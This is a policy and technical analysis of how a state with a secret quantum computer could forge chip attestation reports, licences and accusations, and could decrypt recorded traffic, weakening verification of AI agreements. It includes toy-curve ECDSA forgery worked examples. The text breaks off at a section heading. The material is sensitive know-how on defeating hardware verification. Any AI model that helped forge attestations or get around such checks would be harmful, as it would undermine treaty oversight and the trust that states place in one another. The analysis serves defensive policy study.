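# Secret quantum codebreaking by a state and trust in the verification of AI agreements

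## Chip attestation, AI agreements and the quantum threat to signatures

In chip attestation, a computer chip produces a signed report of its identity and the software it is running, and in some designs its location or the amount of work it has done. The digital signature lets a distant party check that the report came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. Cloud companies already use attestation to assure customers that a rented server runs the software it should. Researchers and legislators now propose using it to enforce export controls on AI chips and to check whether states keep to an agreement that limits AI development.

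Quantum computers threaten chip attestation through its signatures. Almost all signatures in chips today rest on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large, reliable quantum computer, usually called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), could solve them. A state that secretly built one could work out the private keys behind the signatures and forge reports that every other party would accept as genuine. It could also read many messages that its rivals believe to be safe. How much this would harm an AI agreement depends partly on the cryptography and partly on how states behave when they hold such a secret.

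### Keys, signatures and encryption

In the oldest kind of encryption, the sender and receiver share a secret number, called a key, that both scrambles and unscrambles messages. The standard modern method, AES, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and is fast enough to protect whole disks and video calls. Its practical weakness is that both parties must somehow obtain the same key before they can exchange encrypted messages.

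Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this problem. Each party has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the two primes can compute the private key. Elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) relies on a different mathematical problem. Everyone agrees on a curve and a starting point G. The owner picks a secret number d as the private key, then adds G to itself d times, using an addition rule defined for the curve, to get the public key, a point Q = dG. Computing Q from d is fast, but computing d from Q takes about 2^128 steps on the standard curve P-256 and 2^192 on P-384 with the best published methods for ordinary computers. Most chip attestation uses one of these two curves.

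To sign a message, the owner first runs it through a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint, h. In practice, nobody can find two messages with the same fingerprint. In ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve signature, the signer picks a fresh random number k, takes r from the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and computes s = (h + rd)/k, with all arithmetic modulo a fixed number set by the curve. The pair (r, s) is the signature. A checker who knows only Q computes the point (h/s)G + (r/s)Q. For a genuine signature, this point is kG, so its horizontal coordinate matches r.

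A signer needs the private key d to produce a pair that passes this test, but the test does not show how the signer obtained d. Someone who calculated d from the public key Q can therefore make signatures as valid as the rightful owner's.

Public-key methods also let two parties agree on a secret key without already sharing one. Two computers opening a protected connection typically use a public-key exchange to agree on a fresh AES key, then encrypt the traffic with AES. The secrecy of the traffic therefore depends on both methods.

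### How a chip attests

Suppose an inspector in one country wants to know whether a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work) in another country is running approved firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

The chain starts at the factory, where the manufacturer burns a secret number into the chip by permanently blowing tiny fuses. The chip derives a private key from that number, and this key should never leave the chip. The manufacturer then issues a signed certificate, a short document that ties the matching public key to that chip. The manufacturer's most valuable key, the root key, normally stays offline in guarded hardware. It signs certificates for a small number of intermediate keys, which in turn sign the chips' certificates.

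Each time the chip starts up, it hashes every piece of firmware before running it and stores the hashes where later software cannot overwrite them. The inspector then sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip puts the challenge, the hashes, its identity and its settings into a report, signs the report with its private key and sends it back with the certificates. Without the challenge, an operator could record one good report and replay it for years while the chip did something else.

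The inspector's computer checks that the report contains the challenge it just sent. It verifies the chip's signature with the public key in the chip's certificate, then the intermediate key's signature on that certificate, then the root key's signature on the intermediate key's certificate. It already has the root public key, which it obtained from the manufacturer by a separate route. It then checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates and compares the firmware fingerprints with a list of approved versions. If every check passes, the inspector accepts the report.

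In arms control, the inspector is called the verifier and the party being inspected is called the prover. The chip sits in the prover's building, under the prover's physical control. A chain of three or four signatures links the chip to the verifier, and the whole chain is only as secure as the root key at the top.

### What agreements and export controls would use it for

Verifying a chip's location is the use of attestation closest to adoption. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers have moved many of them to China. Satellite positioning is easy to fake and works badly indoors, so the common proposal is to time a signed reply. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns it signed, and the server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be at most 150 kilometres away.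 The signature shows that the reply came from the right chip and not from another device the operator placed near the server.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, which is too rough to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and that the method cannot show who is using the chip. A well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be in a permitted place even without a quantum computer.

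*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that location checks could have a commercial benefit. A government worried about smuggling through third countries might otherwise extend its export controls to them. If it could see where chips ended up and switch off those in forbidden places, companies could keep selling to those third countries. The paper also argues for verification between states as a way to reduce suspicion. A developer or government that thinks its competitors are breaking the rules fears falling behind if it complies, so all of them race. Reports that everyone can check would reduce that fear, provided that everyone believes them.

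An agreement between states might cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. The largest runs need many chips with fast links between them, typically more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s according to O'Gara and colleagues. They describe encrypting the links between components, which would help a verifier establish how many chips work together and could let a rule limit the number. Another approach is to count operations on the chip itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already contains such counters, but engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them, so he considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. For now, thresholds such as the European Union's 10^25 operations rely on figures that developers report themselves.

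The offline licence goes further than reporting, because a chip would work at full capacity only while it held a signed permission limited by time or use. The chip could check this permission without a network connection. The regulator signs and the chip checks, which reverses their roles in reporting. In one design that Ansari reviews, each chip carries thousands of small security blocks that verify an ECDSA signature on the licence and count down an allowance as the chip computes. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, which has 80 billion. The blocks hold the public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed in the chip's physical layout at the factory. This protects the key from tampering, but it also means that no software update could replace it.

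Most of this hardware does not exist yet. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and hardware enforcement, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If development started in 2026, they would be widespread some time between about 2031 and 2034.

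### What is deployed and what is law in late 2026

No international AI agreement yet relies on chip attestation; Ansari describes the proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. The working example is a commercial tool called Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025 by NVIDIA, the American company that dominates AI chip design. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and announced that companies renting out AI chips outside the United States, known as "neoclouds", would have to use it. Voltgrid News observed that NVIDIA gave no start date and no total to compare with the 100,000. Only NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support attestation.

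The rules already in force concern who may buy or rent chips. The newest took effect on 19 November 2026. Overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply firms headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, and those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

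The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would attach verification to the chips themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted over alleged diversion of Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's later *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him that of course they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment,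 so this rests on Foster's word.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily base enforcement on signatures. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. Location pings and periodic on-site audits would both count. The department would have a year from enactment to require some mechanism on exported chips, and Rehman estimates that stronger ones might not become compulsory for about four years. The text also provides for reports to the department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed where it should, including when there is evidence of spoofing or falsification, but a forged signature that passed every check would not trigger a report.

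The bill has moved fast since then. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the defence bill's full text was released on 8 December and included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that the Act is in the House's final version, which Congress was on course to pass within days but which was not yet law as of 9 December.

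Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. This is the American proposal closest to the offline licence, and it would depend heavily on whoever holds the signing key.

### What a quantum computer breaks

In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that finds hidden repetition in a function, which is enough to break both RSA and ECC. For an RSA key with public number N, the algorithm takes some number a and finds the smallest r for which a^r leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. If r is even, the common factors of N and a^(r/2) − 1 will usually include one of the secret primes. For an elliptic-curve key, the algorithm uses the function f(x, y) = xG + yQ. Because Q = dG, where d is the private key, the function has the same value at (x, y) and (x + d, y − 1), so finding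 the step at which it repeats reveals d. An ordinary computer has to search for two inputs that give the same value. A quantum computer evaluates the function on a superposition of inputs and then applies a Fourier transform, in which the contributions from wrong answers cancel and those that reveal the repetition add up. The work grows only as a modest power of the key's length, so longer keys add little protection. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of the same strength against ordinary computers, so a smaller quantum computer could probably break them.

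Shared-key encryption and hash functions have no such repetition for a quantum computer to find. The best general quantum attack on them is a search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996, which reduces the number of trials to roughly its square root. For a 256-bit AES key, that still leaves about 2^128 steps, which have to run one after another, so adding machines speeds up the search less than proportionally. Devising rogue firmware that matches an approved SHA-256 fingerprint would be similarly hard. A CRQC would therefore make the signature on an attestation worthless but leave the fingerprints it covers sound. An eavesdropper with a CRQC would attack the public-key exchange that delivered the AES key rather than AES itself. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) replaces the vulnerable public-key methods with new ones, chiefly ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on keys. These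 are built on problems for which nobody has published an efficient quantum attack.

### How near a CRQC is

No CRQC is publicly known to exist. *Quantum Computing* (October 2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, says that today's machines cannot break the cryptography that federal agencies use. It reports that most industry experts believe someone will develop a CRQC, possibly as soon as the 2030s, and that some predict one within 10 to 20 years. The estimates vary widely because nobody knows how fast the number of qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) will grow or how many a codebreaking machine will need.

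The document is a public version of a sensitive report that GAO issued in September 2025. The 32 quantum experts GAO surveyed gave these predictions as of December 2024, before the warnings of December 2026 about an undisclosed cryptographic discovery. Experts who follow the open literature can say roughly when somebody might be able to build a CRQC, but they are badly placed to say whether a secret programme is ahead of published work.

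GAO also assessed 24 federal agencies against three practices for preparing to move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). None had fully carried them out, in part because they lacked expertise and had no process for listing where they use vulnerable cryptography. Chips abroad with keys fixed at the factory are probably no easier to convert than an agency's own computers.

### The scenario

Suppose that one state, the secret holder, has a working CRQC and the others do not know it. An AI agreement is in force, and its members check one another largely through reports and licences that chips and regulators sign with elliptic-curve keys. The other members may well expect CRQCs to arrive one day, and some may have started to change their signing methods. But the chips already in their data centres still carry the old keys, and the members still trust those chips' reports.

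There is no public evidence that any state secretly has a quantum computer able to break today's digital signatures. The possibility is worth considering because the timelines overlap. Chips with treaty-grade mechanisms could be widespread between about 2031 and 2034, and experts cited by the GAO think a quantum computer capable of breaking the signatures is possible from the 2030s on. An agreement designed around today's signatures might therefore come fully into use just as they stopped being safe.

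The secret holder could act as prover, verifier or accuser at different times. As prover, it can answer other states' challenges to its data centres with whatever the agreement calls for, no matter what its chips are doing. As verifier, it can compare its rivals' reports with messages that those rivals believe to be private. As accuser, it can forge a report of a violation, signed as if by a rival's chips, and show it to the other members. The rival would protest that the report was a forgery, but given what is publicly known, hardly anyone would have reason to believe it. If a rival had genuine evidence that the secret holder cheated, the secret holder could try repudiation, the claim that someone might have forged the evidence, but it would then be telling the world that such forgery is possible.

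## What a state with the signing keys could forge

A state with a secret quantum computer would start any forgery, whether of a report, a licence or an accusation, by computing the private key that matches a public key. The forgeries differ in whose key they need, how many chips that key covers, and what else has to be right before anyone believes the result.

### How a recovered key signs

In ECDSA, a chip's private key is a number d, and its public key is the point

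Q = dG.

Adding the starting point G to itself over and over eventually leads back to the beginning of a cycle, and the length of that cycle, n, is the order of G. If e is the message's fingerprint, read as a whole number, k is the signer's random number and r comes from the horizontal coordinate of kG, the other half of the signature is

s = k⁻¹(e + rd) mod n.

Here "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n, and k⁻¹ is the number whose product with k leaves a remainder of 1. Rearranging gives k = s⁻¹(e + rd). Multiplying G by both sides, and writing Q for dG, gives

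kG = (s⁻¹e)G + (s⁻¹r)Q.

A checker computes the point on the right-hand side, so any signature made with the private key d will pass, whether d came from fuses in the chip or from a quantum computer.

A very small curve shows how a forger could work out a private key from a public one. On y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeping only remainders after division by 17, the point G = (5, 1) has order 19. If a chip's private key is d = 7, its public key is Q = 7G = (0, 6). A forger who knows only G and Q can list the multiples of G: (5, 1), (6, 3), (10, 6), (3, 1), (9, 16), (16, 13), (0, 6). The seventh is Q, so d is 7. On P-256 the list would be far too long for an ordinary computer, but a large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could find d without it, and the forger could then sign a report that the chip never made.

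| Step | The chip signs its own report | The forger signs a different report |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint e | 26 | 11 |
| Random number k | 10 | 3 |
| Point kG | (7, 11) | (10, 6) |
| r | 7 | 10 |
| k⁻¹ mod 19 | 2 | 13 |
| s = k⁻¹(e + 7r) mod 19 | 2 × 75 = 150, which leaves 17 | 13 × 81 = 1,053, which leaves 8 |
| s⁻¹ mod 19 | 9 | 12 |
| Point the checker computes | 6G + 6Q = (7, 11) | 18G + 6Q = (10, 6) |
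| Does its horizontal coordinate equal r? | Yes | Yes |

If the chip had signed the second report itself and happened to pick k = 3, it would have produced the same pair, (10, 8), so examining the signature could not show who made it.

The secret holder needs to know the public key Q, but hiding Q gives little protection once the secret holder has seen one signed message. Anyone with a signature and its message can compute a short list of possible public keys using the formula r⁻¹(sR − eG), where R is a point whose horizontal coordinate is r. In the example, the chip's signature leaves two candidates, (0, 6) and (7, 11), and a second signature would normally show which is right.

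### Which signatures manufacturers use

Manufacturers' documents show that today's chips sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys. AMD and Intel make the processors in the servers that house AI chips, and their attestation covers protected areas where the server operator cannot access a customer's software. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each processor that supports SEV-SNP protection has an ECDSA key on P-384. Two 4,096-bit RSA keys are above it in the certificate chain.

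Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, signs its reports with ECDSA on P-256 (Intel, 2025). A second key, which the processor derives from its fuses, certifies the signing key. Enclaive, a vendor of software for protected computing, says this second key also uses P-256. Intel also specifies P-256 signatures for reports from its newer TDX system, which protects whole virtual machines. According to an Intel presentation (2024), SGX and TDX share one set of certificates.

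Every NVIDIA H100 chip has its own elliptic-curve key pair. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of the H100's security system, traces the chain from that key pair through five certificates to NVIDIA's root. NVIDIA also lists ECDSA on P-384 for every component that reports in the switch trays connecting AI chips in its GB200 racks. One of these components is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many kinds of computer. Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026) announced a version of the common TPM standard that supports ML-DSA for attestation keys.

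| System | Signature on the report | Keys above it in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | Elliptic-curve, one key per chip | Device identity, provisioner, model and root keys |
| NVIDIA GB200 switch components, including the TPM | ECDSA on P-384 | Intermediate keys and an NVIDIA root key |
| AMD processors with SEV-SNP | ECDSA on P-384 | Two RSA keys of 4,096 bits |
| Intel processors with SGX or TDX | ECDSA on P-256 | A P-256 key in the processor and an Intel root key, also on P-256 |
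| TPM standard, version 185 (Trusted Computing Group) | Supports ML-DSA | Each maker's own chain |

Of the schemes in the table, only ML-DSA is designed to withstand a CRQC, but the others might not all become breakable at the same time. An early machine might be able to break the P-384 keys of individual AMD processors before it could break AMD's 4,096-bit root key. Intel's root key uses the same curve as its chips' keys, so recovering it would take about as much work as recovering the key of one processor. Both companies expect their roots to last a long time. AMD's root certificates are valid for 25 years from issue, and Intel's until the end of 2049.

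The new TPM standard does not yet protect many machines. *Q-Day survival guide* (Savage, 2026), a talk by a security engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported in June that the standard's reference code was unfinished and that manufacturing would begin only after it was done. Savage found no public timetable from AMD or NVIDIA for moving attestation to PQC. Intel has committed to full PQC compliance on all new platforms by 2030, but this commitment does not cover processors it sells before then.

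### How far one key reaches

Each H100 GPU has an attestation key that signs its reports and a device identity key that signs the attestation key's certificate. With either key, the secret holder could forge reports from that GPU but no other. Recovering a key for every GPU in a large data centre would be slow. Savage cites an estimate from March 2026 that a machine with 26,000 qubits could recover a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in a few days. Even at one key a day, a single machine would need more than 270 years to recover keys for 100,000 GPUs.

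AMD also ties each processor's key to its firmware version, so a recovered key stops being accepted once verifiers require newer firmware. But to make upgrades smoother, AMD lets customers fetch certificates for firmware it has not yet released. A state with a secret quantum codebreaker that knew a processor's identifier could fetch the same certificates and start recovering the next key before that firmware is released.

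Recovering an intermediate key would avoid most of this effort. NVIDIA's provisioner key signs the identity certificates of many GPUs. Someone who recovered it could certify their own key as belonging to a real GPU, or to one that never existed. The number of chips an intermediate key covers depends on how the manufacturer divides up certification. For the TPMs in its switch trays, NVIDIA uses separate certifying keys for each manufacturing facility, so recovering one of those keys would not let someone forge certificates for TPMs made elsewhere.

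A state with the private root key could forge any certificate below it. The matching public key has to be widely known because every verifier needs a copy. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* provides the root and intermediate certificates for one family of switch trays for download. AMD has a different root for almost every product line, so each root key covers fewer products.

Manufacturers also sign the reference values, the fingerprints of approved firmware that a verifier compares with a chip's report. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a separate root and three-level certificate chain for these signatures. A state that recovered a key from this chain could add its forbidden firmware to the approved list, and the chips' truthful reports would then pass. But it would have to get the false list to the verifier, and anyone who compared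 that list with NVIDIA's copy would notice the extra entry.

A state with a regulator's licence key could sign permissions that every chip holding the matching public key would accept, but it could not use that key to sign reports.

Keys higher in the chain cover more chips, but using them is riskier. If the secret holder has recovered a chip's own key, it can attach that chip's genuine certificate to a forged report, and nothing in the manufacturer's records will conflict with the report. If it has recovered an intermediate or root key, it has to forge certificates that the manufacturer never issued. AMD's certificate service returns the certificate for any real processor on request and an error for a processor that does not exist. A verifier that asked AMD directly would find that a substitute certificate contained a different public key from AMD's copy. Others can also keep a forged certificate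 and examine it later, as investigators did with the false Microsoft certificate in the Flame spyware in 2012.

### Faking compliance

Suppose the secret holder is the prover and wants to hide a training run that breaks the agreement. Its forged reports have to pass the verifier's normal checks. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, the checks for an H100 include asking an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates and comparing 64 measurement records with NVIDIA's reference values.

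The forger can copy nearly all of this. The certificates are genuine, the reference values come from NVIDIA's online service, and the challenge arrives with the verifier's request. Only the signature requires the quantum computer. A careful verifier might also want a report from the server's main processor because, as Intel explains in its guide to GPU attestation, a GPU is not a complete protected environment on its own. The forger might then need keys from two manufacturers, which would take more computing time but no new method.

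The prover also needs to control the channel, which it already does because the chips are in its own building. In NVIDIA's switch trays, a management controller collects the components' reports, and a remote verifier who uses it never communicates with the components directly (NVIDIA). A cheating prover could replace the controller with a computer that fabricates the reports. The random challenge would not prevent this, because that computer could sign it too.

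Location checks, which time a signed reply, would fail in the same way. A prover with the chip's private key could have an ordinary computer near the trusted server sign and send the reply while the chip worked in another country. The server would measure the delay accurately, but for that computer instead of the chip.

The forged reports still have to agree with what people can observe from outside. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full power need around 70 megawatts before cooling. A verifier with access to electricity data would not believe a report that they were idle. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for rough detection, and notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat.

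A cheating prover would therefore do best to report that its chips were busy with permitted work. Ansari accepts that power data alone cannot separate AI training from other work such as climate simulation or financial modelling, and found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Physical monitoring would thus reduce the number of false reports that were believable, but some would remain.

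Inspectors could detect the fraud if they had access to the chips. An inspector who connected trusted equipment directly to a GPU would get a true report, and a usage counter inside the chip might not match months of forged totals. The prover would have to keep inspectors away from the chips doing forbidden work, perhaps by reserving other chips for inspection. It would also have to keep its forged history consistent across thousands of chips, including any that broke down or were sent for repair.

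In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) list three ways to compromise the devices and falsify verification: interfering with manufacture, diverting chips to a secret data centre, and tampering with them inside a known one. All three involve physical access to chips or factories, and breaking limits on AI development would require compromising many devices. A state that used a CRQC to recover a root key would face neither difficulty. The defences Aarne and Petrie propose would still be useful, because they do not depend only on signatures. They want registries of chip factories, chips and data centres, and they expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations and report them to an international body. A registry could show that a country had bought more chips than it reported using, but it would be much less useful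 against a country that declared all its chips and lied about the work they did.

A prover does not always need a quantum computer to forge attestations, since it owns the hardware and can take its time attacking it. In November 2025 Intel told verifiers to refresh their revocation lists after academic researchers made fake attestations with a genuine Intel key, and warned that the fakes would still pass a check against an old list. Intel could revoke the key because the researchers had published their work. A state with a secret quantum computer would not publish, and it could also obtain keys from chips it had never had in its possession.

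### Issuing one's own licences

Offline licences would be easier to forge than reports, because the chip checks them itself and the owner would not need to deceive anyone outside the building. A chip owner who knew the regulator's private key could sign a new licence whenever the old one expired.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a strict version of such a system, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a security processor that monitors everything going in or out. The processor could block computations above a certain size unless the owner had a valid licence. It could also stop the chip altogether unless the owner installed a signed firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Owners could not easily bypass these controls by force, because the enclosure would permanently disable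 the chip if it detected tampering, but forging a signature would not require tampering with the enclosure.

To protect owners from surveillance, Petrie and colleagues also want the chips to work without a network connection and to send nothing to a regulator without the owner's permission. These aims are reasonable, and owners might not accept the chips otherwise. But if the chips worked this way, a regulator would never see the forged licence.

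The owner needs the regulator's public key and could probably get it. Regulators might publish the key, an open-source design would probably include it, and two or three genuine licences would be enough to calculate it. Some designs add a random challenge. In one, thousands of small security blocks on each chip generate their own random numbers (Ansari), which would stop an owner from reusing an old licence. But an owner with the regulator's private key could sign a fresh answer to each challenge. Nobody can change the public key in those blocks, so the same private key would work for as long as the chips did.

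Petrie and colleagues would require k out of n authorised parties to sign each firmware update. This is a good defence against one dishonest or careless signer. Against a CRQC it adds only a fixed amount of work, since the secret holder would have to recover k keys instead of one. If five signatures were required and each key took a few days to recover, the job might take two or three weeks. A state that could sign updates would also gain more than one that could only extend a licence, because it could change the rules the chip enforced as well.

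An online check would be harder to cheat. If the chip had to contact the regulator's server before it could run, the owner would have to imitate the server too, and the regulator might notice that a chip had stopped connecting.

Since the forged licence stays out of sight, evidence of the forgery would have to come from its effects. A data centre whose licences had expired should use less electricity, and a company with a small allowance should not be able to train a very large model. A regulator that got hold of one of the chips could check the licence against its own records and find no record of issuing it. That would show that someone else had signed with the regulator's key, though the regulator would probably suspect a thief or a disloyal employee before codebreaking. The risk of discovery would grow with use. If a government gave forged licences to many companies, more people would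 know that chips were running past their limits, and some might talk.

### Fabricating an accusation

The secret holder could also forge a signed report from a rival's chip, for instance to make it appear that the chip had taken part in a training run far above the agreed limit. Other members could check the signature themselves, so they would find the report much more convincing than an anonymous tip or a satellite photograph.

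To forge the report, the accuser needs the public key of a real chip that the rival owns. If the accuser regularly verifies the rival's chips, it already has this key, because the chip's certificate comes with every report. It also needs a believable account of how it got the report. A regular verifier can choose a challenge, include it in the forgery and claim that the rival's chip replied. Nobody else would have seen the supposed exchange, so other states would have only the two governments' conflicting accounts and a signature that appeared to support the accuser. An accuser with no right to send the chip challenges would have to claim that someone leaked the report, and would face questions about the source.

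Physical facts are more likely to expose an accuser's forgery than a prover's. A prover knows where its own chips are and what they have been doing, and can make its story fit, while an accuser has to guess much of this about a rival's chips. It might forge a report from a chip that was in a repair shop that week, or claim a large run at a data centre that was drawing too little power for one. Reading the rival's messages would reduce this risk but not remove it.

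The rival could respond by inviting inspectors to query the chip directly and examine its power records. This would work best if the alleged activity were still going on. A training run that supposedly ended a year ago would be harder to disprove, especially if the rival's own utility kept the electricity records. The rival's signed logs would help only if other members trusted those signatures but rejected the ones on the accuser's report, and they would have no obvious reason to do so.

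When a prover fakes compliance, no other party knows that the report is false. The greatest danger to the secret holder comes from falsely accusing a rival, because the rival's leaders would know that their chip never made the report, even though it carries a valid signature. They might suspect a stolen key, an insider or a faulty chip before a quantum computer, but they would have a strong reason to find out. A secret holder that valued its secret would probably forge an accusation only when the gain was very large. Even then, it would do better to accuse a state that was already cheating in some other way, since that state might not want inspectors to look closely.

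### When genuine evidence stops convincing

A signature is convincing only as long as people think that nobody but the owner could have made it. Once states suspect that someone has a CRQC, even genuine reports become less convincing. A government caught by a genuine report could claim that a foreign intelligence service forged it, and its accuser could not use the signature to show otherwise. This is repudiation, and it is possible even if nobody has a CRQC, as long as enough people think somebody might.

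Governments can already claim that a thief copied a key. But that excuse usually concerns one key or a few, investigators can look for signs of a break-in, and the manufacturer can revoke the key and replace it. Suspicion of a CRQC would cast doubt on all elliptic-curve and RSA keys at once. There might be no break-in to find, and a replacement key of the same type would be just as vulnerable.

It would also be hard to tell which reports were old enough to trust. Savage warns that we will not know when digital forgery begins. A forger can put any date on a report, so one dated 2031 might come from 2034. A signed timestamp would not help if the timestamping service used the same kind of key. Members could have more confidence in reports they had received and stored themselves at the time. They could also have more confidence in reports whose fingerprints somebody had published before a CRQC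 was plausible, because the hash functions would still be sound.

An inspector who had connected trusted equipment to a chip and watched the result would still have good reason to believe it, but would find it harder to convince other governments. Those governments could no longer rely on checking the chip's signature themselves, so they would have to decide whether to trust the inspector. An agreement whose members jointly punish violations depends heavily on evidence that can persuade states that were not present.

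The secret holder's own truthful reports would also be as doubtful as everyone else's, and it could no longer rely on signatures to prove that a rival had cheated. Compliant states might be even worse off, since they would gain nothing from forgery and would lose an easy way to show that they were keeping the rules. O'Gara and colleagues hoped the reports would calm the fear of falling behind. If the reports stopped convincing people, that fear could return, even among states that had all kept the agreement.

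## What a state with a quantum computer could read

The calculation that recovers a signing key can also decrypt messages. A state with a secret quantum computer could therefore read much of what its rivals send. This would carry less risk of exposure than forging signatures, because the state would not have to send anything to anyone.

### How a recorded session opens

When a data centre connects to an inspector's server, the two computers first agree on AES keys. Most do this with elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. The data centre picks a secret number a and sends the point aG, and the server picks a secret number b and sends the point bG. The data centre then multiplies bG by a, the server multiplies aG by b, and both get abG. They hash that point to make the AES keys, and discard a and b when the session ends.

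On the small curve from the forgery example, with G = (5, 1), suppose the data centre picks 3 and sends 3G = (10, 6), while the server picks 5 and sends 5G = (9, 16). Both then compute 15G = (3, 16). An eavesdropper on the cable records (10, 6), (9, 16) and the encrypted traffic, but cannot compute (3, 16) without knowing 3 or 5. Shor's algorithm would find 3 from (10, 6). The eavesdropper could then multiply (9, 16) by 3, hash the result as the two computers did, and decrypt the recording, even if it was ten years old.

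The secret numbers are new each time, so each calculation opens only one session. Savage cites a few days per key. At that rate, one machine could open roughly a hundred sessions a year, and its owner would have to choose them by who was talking to whom and how much they sent. A link between two data centres would be a good choice, since it may carry hours of traffic under keys from a single exchange. Some servers still use an older method, in which the client encrypts a secret with the server's long-lived RSA key. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) notes that this method lacks forward secrecy, so anyone who recovers that key can open every recorded session that used it.

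The usual post-quantum replacement, X25519MLKEM768, combines an elliptic-curve key exchange, X25519, with ML-KEM. The AES keys depend on the results of both, and a CRQC would recover only the X25519 result.

Data protected only by a shared key would also stay unreadable. If a foreign ministry sends its embassies AES-256 keys by courier, a recording of its cables contains no public key for Shor's algorithm to work on. The same is true of an encrypted disk in a data centre, unless the owner has encrypted a backup of the disk's key with an RSA or elliptic-curve key.

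### What an AI agreement would put on the wire

States that want to show they are complying with an AI agreement have to reveal something about their AI work, which they worry will make them less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security trade-off. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. One of their proposals is a data centre, verified by all sides, that could run checks on secret material without exposing it to the other side. If the material were sent there by cable, though, a rival could record it.

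No such agreement exists yet, so the routes and lifetimes in this table are rough expectations.

| What travels | What a rival could learn | Likely route | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection reports | Which sites the inspectors doubt and what they could not check | Email and shared document systems | Years |
| Chip inventories | How much computing power a state has, and where | A web service run by a registry | About as long as the chips |
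| Training logs | The size, timing and methods of training runs | Monitoring servers | Months to a few years |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model, enough to run a copy | Links between data centres | Until better models overtake it |
| Diplomatic instructions | What a government suspects and what it would concede | Government networks | Through the talks, sometimes for decades |

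Model weights probably have the most commercial value of these. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The eavesdropper would have to record the whole transfer, but recovering a single key might then be enough to obtain the model. Inspection reports would be especially useful to a state that was also forging its own, since they would show which inconsistencies the inspectors had noticed.

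### How much is already protected

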